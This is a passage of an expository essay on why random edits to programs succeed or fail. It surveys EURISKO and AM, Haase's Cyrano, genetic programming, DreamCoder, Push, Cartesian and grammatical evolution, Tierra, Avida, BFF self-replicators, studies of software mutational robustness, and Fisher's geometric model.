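Lenat suggested that there might be little left to discover in elementary mathematics, or that EURISKO's mathematical knowledge was organised too rigidly and traditionally. If the second explanation is right, slots that suit heuristics in general can still be a poor fit for the heuristics of a particular subject.

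The simulated evolution experiment compared random and guided mutation more directly. Artificial animals competed, and the fittest produced mutated offspring. The animals made almost no progress when mutation was random, but improved quickly when heuristics guided it. Lenat's 1983 paper gives no figures for either case.

The heuristics recorded which changes occurred together in successful animals. If an improved animal had changes in two traits, later mutations of the first trait were more likely to change the second too. A single generation could then produce an animal with thicker fur, more fat, a whiter coat and smaller ears. If four traits each change independently with a probability of 1%, all four change together once in 100 million births. If a change in the first trait instead gives each of the others a 50% chance of changing, all four change together once in 800 births.

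Friedberg's machine scored each instruction separately, so it couldn't learn that two instructions worked only as a pair. EURISKO stored such dependencies in its heuristics and used them to choose the next edits. The method still needs some animals to improve by chance before it has anything to record.

### Edits to EURISKO's own code

EURISKO also had units for 200 common Lisp functions and about half of its own functions, so it could edit parts of itself. Two of the Lisp functions were EQUAL, which checks whether two structures have the same contents, and EQ, which is faster and checks whether they are the same object in memory. Two separate copies of the list `(1 2)` pass EQUAL but fail EQ.

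Lenat had not recorded any connection between the Lisp functions EQ and EQUAL, but EURISKO correctly conjectured from examples that EQ was a special case of EQUAL. It then tried running EQ first inside EQUAL, which made EQUAL faster. This revealed a small flaw in EURISKO's version of Lisp, and programmers immediately fixed it.

EURISKO then swapped the two tests throughout its own code. Replacing EQUAL with EQ usually caused bugs, and replacing EQ with EQUAL usually achieved nothing. A few swaps improved the code. Lenat had written it fairly carefully, so he had usually chosen the right test already. EURISKO also derived the rule that a programmer should use EQ instead of EQUAL wherever possible to save time. The rule is sound, but it doesn't help with the hard part, which is knowing where EQ can replace EQUAL.

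EURISKO had similar trouble when it generalised predicates by removing conditions joined by AND, because some of those conditions protected others. After several errors, it produced a heuristic that distinguished tests that had to run in sequence from tests that could run in any order. Only the second kind were good candidates for removal.

According to Lenat, EURISKO succeeded in editing programs only when they were written as units. He described large programs as carefully engineered objects in which almost any random change causes an error. This supports his view that slots were necessary, but they were not sufficient. Lenat also used units for EURISKO's control code, which chose the next task and the rules to apply to it. He wanted the program to improve this code, but every attempt caused bugs. He attributed the failures to EURISKO's limited knowledge of programming and of how learning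 works.

Greiner pointed out that to make EURISKO work on its least interesting task first, a user would only have to find the unit that picked the next task and change `<` to `>`. He presented this as an advantage of the design, and it is one for a user who wants that result. But a program that made the same change to itself without understanding it would spend its time on its worst ideas, because a readable format makes harmful edits to the improver as easy as helpful ones.

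### One author and no control runs

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Lenat, who built the program, chose its tasks, judged its output and wrote the reports. He called his examples anecdotal and thought it was too early for a formal analysis. He also admitted that his explanation of why EURISKO worked was somewhat circular, because he had derived his criteria for a suitable subject from the same successes and failures they were meant to explain.

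The tournaments and Gibbons's laboratory independently confirmed that the fleets could win and that the device worked. Most discovery programs of the time had no such confirmation. These checks don't show that slots were responsible, because Lenat also moved to new subjects and changed the set of heuristics while he was dividing up the code. During the Traveller runs, he regularly removed bad rules before they could do more damage, so the results reflect his judgement as well as the program's own success rate.

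Lenat reported neither of two experiments that could have separated these causes. One would apply the same random edits to the same heuristics in both forms and count the useful results, without removing any by hand. The other would let EURISKO design a fleet with no morning reviews.

Greiner's draft also suggests that people did more of the work than the published examples indicate. Its file date is March 1981, about three months before the main Traveller runs. In it, Greiner still called EURISKO a proposed program, illustrated its abilities with an imaginary conversation, and left the section on the structure of heuristics empty apart from a short introduction. He also wrote that users made almost all the significant changes to the system. He did not submit the draft to that summer's international conference on artificial intelligence, and it may have been out of date by June, but it still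 makes accounts of the program redesigning itself harder to accept without question.

### The recovered source code

For forty years, nobody outside Lenat's circle could check these accounts against the program. He kept the code private, and in later decades said he had no copy. In November 2023, a programmer found it in SAILDART, a public archive of old files from Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame described searching for file names from Lenat's thesis on AM and finding his personal files, which included AM, EURISKO and material for Traveller. The files had been password-protected until Lenat's death that year.

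In 2024, another programmer got EURISKO running on Medley Interlisp, a revived version of the system Lenat wrote it for. White_Flame says this required almost no changes. The public repository that now holds Lenat's code includes instructions for loading it. So EURISKO was a real and largely complete program, which the published papers alone could not establish.

Running the program is a much weaker test than repeating its discoveries, and White_Flame reported no new run of the fleet, circuit or mathematics experiments. The files could also contain rules that EURISKO learned in earlier runs or that Lenat corrected by hand, and a researcher would have to remove these before repeating an experiment. The researcher could then apply thousands of edits to the remaining heuristics, once with their code divided into slots and once with the same code joined into two blocks, and measure the difference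 that Lenat only described.

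## Why do edits stop paying off as a system grows?

AM's edits worked best early in a run. Its first definitions were a couple of lines of Lisp, but because it built new concepts out of old ones, later definitions ran to half a page. Lenat reported that the same operators then no longer had a high hit rate, though he gave no figures.

Lenat listed four possible remedies. AM could have used new mutation operators, but he didn't expect anyone to find those often. New heuristics could have guided the edits so that they relied less on luck, which was EURISKO's original purpose. New slots or programming primitives could have made the definitions short again. Finally, a human expert could have worked alongside the program. Lenat thought the last two were the most powerful, but EURISKO's subjects had few or no experts, so the remaining option was to add new slots or primitives.

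### How names shorten a search

Suppose a language has 10 symbols and a useful concept is 12 symbols long. The concept is one of 10¹² possible strings. Now suppose it contains two five-symbol parts that also appear in other concepts. If the system names each part, the vocabulary grows to 12 symbols, but the concept shrinks to four symbols, two of which are the new names. It is now one of 12⁴ = 20,736 possible strings, about 48 million times fewer than before.

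Names help edits in the same way. If replacing the first part with the second would give a better concept, an edit to the long version may have to change five symbols at once, while an edit to the short version changes only one.

Each new name also makes concepts that don't use it harder to find. A concept that contains neither named part is still 12 symbols long, but there are now 12¹² strings of that length, about nine times as many as before. A name is worth adding only if it shortens enough of the concepts the system will look for later.

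AM's concepts had names, and one definition could refer to another by name, as the definition of a set of sets refers to "set". This did not stop the definitions from growing.

### Concepts that later rules can use

Kenneth Haase, who rebuilt parts of AM and EURISKO at MIT, called a representation tight if small changes in syntax produce meaningful changes in semantics. He agreed that Lisp gave AM a tight representation at first. But each new concept becomes part of the language used to define later ones, so the program has to keep that language tight as it grows.

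By his count, multiplication was only one step away from AM's starting vocabulary, and the function that lists a number's divisors was five steps away. An exhaustive search would eventually have found both. To get much further, a program has to build on its own results, and the number of candidates then grows rapidly. An operator that combines two concepts can make 115 × 115 = 13,225 new ones from AM's original 115. If the program keeps them all, the next round has about 178 million pairs to try. It therefore has to keep only a few concepts, and they must be ones it can build on.

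Haase derived two requirements from this. Concept formation must be modular, with explicit inputs and results, so that later rules can use them. It must also be consistent, producing results of the same kind as its inputs, so that the same procedure can work on them again.

One of AM's rules met both requirements. If some but not most members of one class also belonged to another, the rule defined the class of things that belonged to both. For example, some square numbers are even, so the rule can define the even squares. A few even squares, such as 64, are also cubes, so AM can apply the rule again to the result.

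CANONIZE, the operation AM used to arrive at numbers, met neither requirement. It replaced every item in a list with the same token, which grouped lists by length. AM kept only the standard lists of tokens and never recorded the groups as concepts, so a person had to recognise that each standard list stood for a group. Other rules couldn't examine the groups or use them to define anything else.

CANONIZE also couldn't work on the numbers it had produced. According to Haase, it recognised only groupings that came from simple changes to a list, such as reordering, adding, deleting or replacing items. Fractions need a different kind of grouping. The pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) all represent one half, and their standard form is the pair in lowest terms, (1, 2). Finding it requires dividing both numbers by a common factor, which isn't one of those list changes. AM used CANONIZE only once,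 although its other rules went on to define multiplication and primes.

Lenat argued that long definitions make useful edits rare. Haase added that a rule that can't process its own results closes off a whole line of discovery, however short the definitions are. Neither measured the hit rate over the course of a run, so it isn't clear how much each problem contributed to AM's decline.

### What Cyrano achieved

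Haase tested his ideas in a program called Cyrano. The first version closely followed the design of AM and EURISKO, and Haase reported that it reproduced about half of AM's published performance. This is evidence that AM's results did not depend entirely on Lenat's code, although Haase had talked to Lenat and spent some hours using EURISKO.

He then redesigned Cyrano to meet the two requirements. Every concept became either a type, which is a class of objects, or a mapping between types. When the new design groups lists by length, each group, such as all lists with five items, is itself a type. Operations on the lists carry over to the groups, so joining lists becomes addition. Because the groups are ordinary types, the program can in principle group them again, for instance by the remainder when the list length is divided by three.

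In March 1987, Haase described such further steps as future work. Cyrano had not advanced far enough to show how a program should choose among the many groupings it could define. Haase also expected the rules that guide the search to become less effective as the vocabulary grew, so a program would eventually have to revise them too. In his two papers, he makes a good case that AM's concept formation was flawed, but he reports no run in which the new design kept the hit rate from falling.

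### Splitting an overloaded slot

EURISKO renewed its vocabulary by defining new kinds of slot while it ran. In the microchip work, each device's unit had a slot called Parts, which worked well while devices were simple but came to hold dozens and sometimes hundreds of entries as the designs grew. One heuristic looked for slots with at least three times the average number of entries and proposed dividing them. Another suggested ways to group the entries, such as by format. The entries for gates, wires and regions of treated semiconductor had different formats, so EURISKO gave each kind its own slot and stopped using Parts.

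Suppose a device has 100 parts, 25 of each of four kinds, and an operator replaces one part with a copy of another chosen at random. If all the parts are in a single Parts slot, only about a quarter of the replacements are the same kind as the part they replace. If each kind has its own slot and the operator picks both parts from the same slot, every replacement is the same kind.

According to Lenat, EURISKO defined an average of one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found. The proportion was much higher in the mathematics runs. He thought the program needed new slots to keep from getting bogged down. But the rule that split Parts responded to crowding, which is only a rough sign that edits have become less useful, and Lenat did not report hit rates before and after a split.

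### Functions that evolve with the program

Long programs are also a problem in genetic programming, which creates new programs by mutating and recombining the ones that score best. In the early 1990s, John Koza, one of the field's founders, introduced automatically defined functions. With these, each program has a main part and one or more small functions that the main part can call, and mutation and recombination can change both.

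Consider a program that checks whether an odd number of its inputs are true. With two inputs, *a* and *b*, it can be written in seven symbols:

```
(and (or a b) (nand a b))
```

Here `nand` is true unless both inputs are true, so the whole expression is true when exactly one input is true. With eight inputs, a program can apply this pattern to pairs, then to pairs of the results, and so on. The pattern uses each input twice, so writing the program out in full takes 21 copies of the pattern and 127 symbols. Defining the pattern once as a function takes 7 symbols, and the main part of the program then takes 15.

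A single edit to the definition also changes every use of the pattern, whereas the long version would need the same edit in 21 places. But a bad edit to a shared function damages everything that calls it. In the basic method, the user decides in advance how many functions each program has and how many inputs they take, and evolution fills in the functions.

### Choosing names by compression

Koza's functions belong to a single program that evolves to solve one problem, whereas DreamCoder (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2021) builds a library of functions from the solutions to many problems and uses it to solve harder ones. It repeats three steps. It first searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, each specified by a few examples. It then looks for parts that the solutions share and adds them to the library. Finally, it trains a neural network to predict which functions a task is likely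 to need, using both solved tasks and practice tasks made from random programs. DreamCoder builds candidate programs from scratch, in order of estimated probability, and does not mutate old ones, so it tests how vocabulary affects search in general.

The second phase chooses which names to keep by looking for the library that minimises the total length of its definitions and all the solutions rewritten to use them. For example, a function `double`, defined as `(+ x x)`, shortens `(+ 1 1)` and `(+ 5 5)` to `(double 1)` and `(double 5)`. Each use saves one symbol and the body of the definition adds three, so the function reduces the total length from the fourth use onwards. DreamCoder's actual measure is based on probabilities, but it makes the same trade-off.

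The shared part is often hard to see. One program might double every number in a list and another subtract one from every number. Written with basic operations, both are recursive functions with the arithmetic inside the recursion, and they have few meaningful pieces in common. DreamCoder rewrites each program in many equivalent ways, including versions that separate the arithmetic from the recursion. Both programs then contain the same recursion, which is the standard function `map`. It applies any given operation to each item in a list. This example has about 10¹⁴ rewritings, which DreamCoder stores in a graph of about a million nodes by keeping their common pieces only once. It can compute this graph in minutes.

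Each new function can call earlier ones, so the library meets Haase's requirement that a system be able to build on its own results. In one run, DreamCoder learned to filter a list, then to find the largest item, then the *n*th largest, and finally to sort the list by taking the largest, second largest and so on. The sorting program made five function calls, and DreamCoder found it in less than ten minutes. The same program in the original vocabulary had 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimated that a brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find it.

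In an earlier version of the paper, Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) also tested DreamCoder on 108 text-editing problems. Before learning, it solved 3.7% of them within ten minutes; after learning, it solved 79.6%. In another experiment, it started with recursion and a few basic functions from 1959 Lisp. After about five days on 64 processors, it had solved 20 introductory programming tasks and reinvented `map` and other standard tools of modern functional programming. DreamCoder built much of its own language, whereas AM had relied on one that people had already suited to mathematics.

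Ellis and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time in six subjects to find out which mattered. In drawing pictures and planning towers of blocks, the complete system solved nearly all the test problems, but it never solved more than 60% when either the growing library or the neural network was removed. They also tried adding whole solutions to the library without compression, the search for shared parts. In every subject, the complete system solved at least as many problems as the best alternative. That allows for ties, so compression may not have helped in every subject.

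The library needs the network because a larger vocabulary gives the search more options at each step. In the example with 12 symbols, a network that correctly narrowed each choice to three would reduce the 20,736 candidates to 81. The experiments also suggest that the two parts improve each other. Ellis and colleagues found that systems with the network developed deeper libraries (more layers of functions built on other functions), and that systems with deeper libraries tended to solve more problems.

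Unlike AM, DreamCoder could check its programs against known answers for most tasks, and people had chosen the tasks so that easy ones led to hard ones. The researchers warned that easy problems about lists would not prepare it for hard problems about graphs, since the two need different functions. The system can renew its vocabulary only if it can already solve some problems that use the functions it will need next.

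Later work has combined library learning with language models. In LILO, a system described in *Atomic Units of X* (2026), a language model helps write the programs, a separate algorithm compresses them, and the system automatically documents the resulting functions. The paper argues that such methods still lack a general way to compare the efficiency of different vocabularies across subjects, because they measure compression only within a collection of programs.

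Compressing old solutions also may not produce the best vocabulary for new problems. If every past task involved doubling, compression favours a doubling function, even if the next tasks involve tripling and a function that multiplies by any number would be more useful. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) compared the helper functions people built over a series of tasks with those that models chose. It also cites earlier evidence that DreamCoder-style learning only partly explains which abstractions people reuse, because people also prefer solutions that take less physical effort.

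## Which programming languages survive random edits?

EURISKO's slots made edits safer in a language that Lenat had not designed for random change. Other researchers tried to design languages in which every edit produces a program that runs. These languages prevent most of the failures in the counting function at the start, such as misspelt words and undefined names. The edited program may still be useless, though, and each language has its own gaps.

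### Branches that fit anywhere

Koza's genetic programming stores a program as a tree. In `(+ (* x x) 3)`, the addition is at the root, and `(* x x)` and `3` are its branches. Koza's main operator, subtree crossover, picks a random branch in each of two programs and swaps them. Suppose the two programs are:

```
(+ (* x x) 3)
(- (/ x 2) 5)
```

Swapping `(* x x)` with `(/ x 2)` gives two new programs:

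```
(+ (/ x 2) 3)
(- (* x x) 5)
```

Every branch is a complete expression, so the parentheses always balance. But a complete expression can still crash when it runs. Koza therefore required closure, meaning every function must accept every value that any function or input can produce. Ordinary division violates closure because it is undefined when the divisor is zero, so Koza replaced it with a protected version that returns 1 in that case.

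Closure prevents crashes partly by hiding mistakes. The expression `(/ x (- x x))` divides by zero, so it is undefined in ordinary arithmetic, but with protected division it returns 1 for every `x`. Closure is also awkward when programs mix data types. If some branches return numbers and others return true or false, the designer must either decide what `(+ 3 true)` means or allow swaps only between branches of the same type.

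Closure also doesn't limit how much a swap changes. A swap near the root can replace most of a program, and a branch that was useful in one place may be useless in another. *Instruction-Level Design of Local Optimisers using Push GP* (2019) points out that an instruction's effect in a tree depends on its position.

### Instructions that can do nothing

Lee Spector designed the language Push for evolving programs. A Push program keeps its data on stacks, which are piles of values where instructions add and remove items at the top. Each type of data has its own stack, so an instruction that adds integers can never receive a truth value. If a stack has too few values for an instruction, the instruction does nothing and the program continues.

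The table shows three edits to a program that calculates 2 × 3 + 4. The result is the number on top of the integer stack when the program ends.

| Edit | New program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | `2 3 INTEGER.* 4 INTEGER.+` | 10 |
| Delete the 3 | `2 INTEGER.* 4 INTEGER.+` | 6, because the multiplication has only one number and does nothing |
| Replace the multiplication | `2 3 BOOLEAN.AND 4 INTEGER.+` | 7, because AND finds no truth values and does nothing |
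| Move the addition to the front | `INTEGER.+ 2 3 INTEGER.* 4` | 4, because the addition finds no numbers and does nothing |

Push's only syntax rule is that parentheses must balance (Spector, Klein and Keijzer, *The Push3 Execution Stack and the Evolution of Control*, 2005). Systems usually store Push programs as trees, which keeps the parentheses balanced automatically. Values can stay on a stack until a later instruction uses them, so what an instruction does depends less on its exact position than it does in Koza's trees.

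A Push program can finish with an empty output stack, in which case the system returns a special token instead of an answer (*Effective Adaptive Mutation Rates for Program Synthesis*, 2024). A program can also loop forever, so Spector and colleagues limited each run to between 150 and 1,000 steps.

The programs that Spector and colleagues evolved contained a lot of clutter. One correctly reversed any list but had 56 instructions, and automatic simplification cut it to 7. Another run found a very short program for factorials (such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) because Push has a loop instruction that counts down and supplies each number in turn, which they called a happy coincidence. Evolution could also solve most of their problems without Push's explicit loop instructions, but most of those solutions were convoluted and failed on inputs outside the test set.

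Push programs can also edit their own code as they run, and in some versions they produce their own offspring. But few people write software in stack-based languages like Push, and *Code Building Genetic Programming* (2020) notes that Push programs are hard to translate into more common languages.

### Lists of numbers that stand for programs

Two other methods edit a list of whole numbers and translate it into a program before each run. In Cartesian genetic programming, which Julian Miller developed from work on digital circuits, the numbers describe a graph. Each node has a function and the numbers of the earlier nodes that supply its inputs. Here is a small example:

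| Node | Function | Takes its inputs from | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Input | | *x* |
| 1 | Input | | *y* |
| 2 | Add | 0 and 1 | *x* + *y* |
| 3 | Subtract | 0 and 1 | *x* − *y* |
| 4 | Multiply | 2 and 2 | (*x* + *y*)² |

The program's output is node 4. Node 3 is inactive because nothing uses its value, so edits to it are neutral. But changing one number, node 4's second input, from 2 to 3 activates node 3, and the output becomes (*x* + *y*)(*x* − *y*), or *x*² − *y*².

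The mutation operator chooses only functions that exist and nodes that come earlier in the list. Every graph therefore runs, provided its functions satisfy closure, and it always stops because it can't contain a loop. However, the standard method can't express programs that need loops. It also doesn't guarantee that a small edit has a small effect, since changing one number can connect or disconnect a large part of the graph.

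In grammatical evolution, the numbers choose rules from a grammar, which is a list of the ways to build an expression. Suppose the grammar allows four replacements for the symbol `E`:

```
0: (E + E)
1: (E * E)
2: x
3: 1
```

The system starts with a single `E` and reads the list of numbers 4, 6, 3, 2, 6. It divides each number by four, uses the remainder to choose a rule, and applies that rule to the leftmost `E`. The 4 gives `(E + E)`, the 6 gives `(x + E)` and the 3 gives `(x + 1)`. No `E` is left, so the last two numbers have no effect.

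Changing the 4 to an 8 is neutral, because both leave remainder 0. Changing the 6 to a 5 gives `((E * E) + E)`, which the remaining numbers complete as `((1 * x) + x)`, a program that doubles `x`. Editing that one number also changed how every number after it was interpreted. Grammatical evolution can therefore have low locality even though its programs obey the grammar.

An edit can also leave the program unfinished. If too many numbers choose rules 0 and 1, the list runs out while some `E`s remain. Systems commonly reuse the list from the start, but reject the program if it is still unfinished after a set number of passes.

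The advantage of a grammar is that it can describe a language people already use. For example, *Choose Your Programming Copilot* (2021) notes that grammar-guided methods can produce Python. Whoever writes the grammar can also leave out constructions that are unlikely to help.

### Machine code without numeric addresses

In 1991, the biologist Thomas Ray presented Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs copied themselves, with random errors, and competed for memory and processor time. The programs were in a kind of machine code, which random edits usually break. One reason is that a jump instruction normally gives its destination as a number. If an edit inserts an instruction near the start of the program, every later instruction moves by one place and many of these numbers become wrong.

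Ray (1995) said that two features made Tierra's language unique: a very small instruction set without numeric operands, and addressing by template. Each jump is followed by a short pattern of `nop0` and `nop1`, two instructions that otherwise do nothing. The computer searches for the complementary pattern and continues from there. For example, `jmp nop0 nop0 nop1` leads to the nearest `nop1 nop1 nop0`. If an edit inserts an instruction between the jump and its destination, the destination moves but the jump still reaches it. If there is no match within the search limit, the computer ignores the jump.

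Tierra had 32 instructions, each specified by five bits, so flipping any bit gave another valid instruction. An edit to a pattern used to locate a jump's target could still send the jump to the wrong place, even into another program. Parasites, short programs that had lost their own copying code, relied on such jumps to run a neighbour's.

Ray wrote in his notes on Tierra's language, *Instruction Set #1*, that he designed it to run only one program, the 80-instruction ancestor of all the others. Tierra's programs could evolve better ways to copy themselves, but the language had no instructions for input or output, so they couldn't take in a problem or report an answer.

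### Harmful edits on the way to EQU

Avida, a later platform for self-copying programs, also uses patterns for jumps, but it lets programs read inputs, and it rewards them for certain calculations. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to test whether random edits could build a function that needs many instructions to work together.

The function was EQU, which compares two 32-bit strings and outputs 1 wherever they match and 0 wherever they differ. Avida's only logical instruction is `nand`, and computing EQU requires using it at least five times. The shortest program the researchers could write for EQU had 19 instructions. With 26 instructions to choose from, there are about 8 × 10²⁶ sequences of that length.

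Each population started with 3,600 copies of one 50-instruction program. Fifteen of its instructions did the copying and the other 35 did nothing, which left room for new code. Each copied instruction had a 0.25% chance of changing into another. Each new program also had a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. Each copy of the ancestor had 0.225 mutations on average.

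Programs earned extra processing time for performing any of nine logical functions. The simplest doubled a program's speed, and EQU multiplied it by 32. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When the researchers rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50, although those populations tested more variants on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million).

In another 360 populations, one or two of the simpler functions earned no reward, and 124 of these populations evolved EQU. No particular simpler function was necessary, but the programs needed rewards for some of them.

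In one population, Lenski and colleagues traced every change between the ancestor and the first program that performed EQU. Of the 111 steps, 45 improved the program, 48 were neutral and 18 were harmful. These counts cover only the lineage that led to EQU, so they don't measure how often a random mutation helps. Across Avida, only a small fraction of mutations are beneficial.

Two of the harmful steps more than halved a program's rate of reproduction. One of them, at step 110, destroyed its ability to perform NAND, a simpler rewarded function. The next mutation produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the mutation at step 110, the program could no longer perform EQU.

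In five of the 23 successful populations, the mutation just before EQU was harmful, and in three of those five, EQU depended on that mutation. An improver that immediately discarded every worse version could not have taken those three routes, although it might have found others. Populations in Avida could take them because a worse program still had some chance to reproduce before competitors replaced it.

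Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding functions that lead towards EQU. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages. That is a fair answer in biology, but an engineer still has to find intermediate rewards that lead to the desired program.

### Replicators from random bytes

Tierra and Avida both began with a hand-written program that could copy itself. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with random bytes instead. Koza had already found self-copying Lisp programs by random search, as *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts, but the 2024 experiments compared several languages.

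BFF, the main language in these experiments, has ten instructions, which move two pointers, change a byte, copy a byte or form loops. A byte can have 256 values, and nearly all those that aren't instructions do nothing, so most random edits leave a program that runs. A typical experiment had 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each. In each round, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one program and split it in two again. The computer didn't score or reward programs, but one could spread by copying itself over others, since programs could overwrite themselves and their partners.

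Self-copying programs took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. The proportion was about the same when the researchers turned off background mutation. They concluded that self-copying arose mostly from programs modifying themselves and one another, and less from random edits.

Replicators appeared far more readily in some languages than in others. In a version of Forth, a stack-based language, a single byte could copy itself to the next program, and replicators took over in almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, none appeared even after billions of executions. Replicators are possible in SUBLEQ, and one that the researchers wrote by hand often took over when they added it. But their shortest one was 60 bytes long, and even in a modified version of the language, a replicator needed 25 bytes. Lenat had similarly explained AM's success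 by arguing that random edits find what can be expressed briefly in a language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expected length to matter a great deal but did not think it was the only factor.

In a follow-up, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) challenged the earlier view of random edits. They developed a test that could recognise a single replicator in *BFF* before it spread, then compared BFF's interacting programs with programs made from random bytes.

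| Source of programs | Average number tested before a replicator appeared |
|---|---|
| Interacting programs | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| As above, with the value 64 made as common as an instruction | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can set the two pointers exactly one program length apart, so a copy lands in the right place. Every row uses the same language, but changing how often each byte appears raises the hit rate of random sampling about 300-fold. Evolvability, a representation's capacity to produce improved variants, therefore depends on the mutation operator as well as the language.

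The advantage remained when the researchers mutated existing programs gradually, giving each byte a 1% chance of changing at every step. The best distribution needed about 990,000 programs, compared with 440 million when all bytes were equally likely. The 2024 paper's conclusion now looks too strong. Replicators need interaction to spread, but Knierim and colleagues showed that well-chosen random edits find them at least as quickly as interaction does. However, their best distribution drew on knowledge of how BFF replicators work, and somebody searching for an unfamiliar kind of program would lack such knowledge.

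Another follow-up shows that programs can become more robust while the language stays the same. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) used the machine code of the Z80, a real microprocessor. They started with 524,288 random 32-byte programs and divided them into 32 groups, each with its own polynomial to calculate. A program that gave correct answers got more chances to run with a neighbour, but it still had to copy itself.

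The early replicators copied two bytes at a time with a chain of instructions that filled the entire program. Later ones used the Z80's block-copy instruction, which needed only a few bytes of set-up. These later replicators survived random changes more often and eventually took over, even without any tasks. Tasks sped up the takeover because the shorter copying code left room for calculations.

The groups occasionally exchanged programs, which was essential for the harder polynomials. Separate populations, each 32 times the size of one group, solved at most 15 of the simplest tasks. A graded score for nearly correct answers did not help them significantly. As in Avida, the search could build on solutions to easier problems.

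But self-copying used space and introduced errors. When Cicala and colleagues made the system copy programs automatically and exactly, evolution solved more of the harder tasks.

### What ordinary software tolerates

Most useful software isn't written in the languages described so far. *Software Mutational Robustness* (Schulte, Fry and colleagues, 2012) measured how random edits affected 22 existing programs. Fourteen were practical programs such as a web server and a compression tool, four came from a standard collection for testing research, and four were simple sorting programs.

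Their mutation operators copied, deleted or swapped whole statements in C or single instructions in assembly code, a readable form of machine code. These edits are much less disruptive than changing single characters. The researchers edited only code that the tests ran, and counted different edits as one if they produced the same compiled program. On average, 36.8% of the edited programs still passed all their tests, and the lowest share for any original program was 21.2%.

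Nearly two-thirds of these edits broke the program, even though the operators worked with complete statements or instructions, so the result is consistent with the claim that random edits usually break ordinary code. The source language also made some difference. For sorting programs compiled to assembly code, an average of 18.6% of edits were neutral when the original was in OCaml, 24.6% for C, 28.6% for Haskell and 39.5% for C++.

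Weak tests could explain part of the result. The neutral share averaged 26.7% for the sorting programs, whose tests ran every instruction, and 29.8% for the research collection, which had thousands of tests per program. It was 43.7% for the practical programs, whose tests ran only about 38% of the code on average. For one sorting program, the share rose to 84.8% when the test checked only that the program ran without crashing.

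Schulte and colleagues concluded that robustness does not depend strongly on the tests. A substantial share of edits does remain neutral under good tests, but the share for a single program can change a lot with the tests used. In the assembly code of an audio encoder, 22.1% of edits were neutral with a set of 10 tests and 72.3% with a set of 40. More tests can catch more damage, but they also run more code, which changes where the edits fall. The figures for the well-tested programs, between a quarter and a third, are a safer guide.

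The researchers examined by hand 35 neutral edits to a sorting program. All 35 versions still sorted correctly. Twelve printed different spacing, ten changed internal values that didn't affect the answer, and six did redundant work. The rest included one that had lost an optimisation.

Neutral edits can also accumulate. The researchers tested sorting programs after each edit and kept only the versions that passed, eventually producing programs 250 edits away from the original. The share of edits that were neutral rose along the way, partly because the programs filled up with useless instructions. It rose slightly even when the researchers rejected any version longer than the original.

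Some apparently neutral edits were improvements. Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and generated 5,000 neutral versions of each program, judging neutrality with tests that did not detect the bugs. They then ran a separate test for each bug. The new versions fixed 12 of the 55 bugs, and most of the fixes changed code elsewhere in the program.

Of the 55,000 neutral versions, 207 (about one in 270) repaired at least one bug. If about a third of all edits were neutral, roughly one edit in 800 repaired a bug. A compression tool and a web server accounted for two-thirds of the successful versions, while three of the programs had none.

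## When does an edit help and not merely do no harm?

When Schulte and colleagues edited ordinary software, about a third of the edits did no harm, but only about one in 800 repaired a bug. A language designer can raise the share of harmless edits without raising the share of repairs, for instance by filling the language with instructions that do nothing.

### From text to behaviour

Every representation maps each possible text to the behaviour it produces when run. Biologists call this the genotype–phenotype map, where the genotype is an organism's DNA and the phenotype is its body and behaviour. An edit replaces one text with a neighbouring text, so the map determines how the edit changes behaviour. Wagner and Altenberg (1996), in *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, argued that this map determines whether mutation and selection can improve a complex system at all.

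Wagner and Altenberg took their evidence from computing because biologists can't easily test the claim. Living species have all evolved successfully, and nobody can rebuild a fly with a different genetic system to see whether it evolves worse, but a programmer can make that kind of comparison. They contrasted Friedberg's machine, where mutations practically randomised what a program did, with Koza's trees, where swapping branches led to programs that performed well on complex tasks. The comparison is imperfect because the two men worked on different tasks and Koza had the benefit of more than thirty years of progress in computers. Wagner and Altenberg also wrote that adaptive evolution was impossible in Friedberg's system, although Friedberg had reported limited success.

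Researchers have identified two conditions for improving a system step by step. First, small changes to a program's text should, on average, cause small changes in performance, so that better programs tend to lie near good ones. Second, improving one part must not undo earlier improvements elsewhere.

The first condition is locality, and a small example shows why the average is not enough. Suppose a program stores a number from 0 to 7 as three bits, an edit flips one bit, and the evaluator prefers numbers closer to 4. The table shows part of two codes for these numbers.

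| Number | Ordinary binary | Gray code |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 010 | 011 |
| 3 | 011 | 010 |
| 4 | 100 | 110 |
| 5 | 101 | 111 |

If a search for the number 4 has reached 3, which is 011 in ordinary binary, flipping one bit gives 2, 1 or 7. All of these are further from 4, so a search that keeps only improvements is stuck. In Gray code, 3 is 010, and flipping the first bit gives 110, which is 4. A random flip changes the number by about 2.3 on average in both codes, but Gray code does better because consecutive numbers are always one flip apart, so some flip always leads closer to the goal.

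### Fisher's geometric model

In 1930, the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher worked out, for a simple case, how often a random change helps. Suppose *n* numbers, called traits, completely describe an organism or program, so that it is a point in *n*-dimensional space. One point is the optimum, and points closer to it are better. An edit moves the organism or program a distance *r* in a random direction.

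If the organism starts at distance *z* from the optimum and the edit's direction makes an angle θ with the direction of the optimum, the new squared distance is *z*² + *r*² − 2*zr* cos θ. The edit therefore helps only if cos θ is greater than *r*/2*z*. In a space of many dimensions, almost all directions are nearly at right angles to any given direction, so cos θ is usually close to zero. It approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√*n*. For large *n*, the chance that an edit helps is therefore about

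1 − Φ(*r*√*n* / 2*z*)

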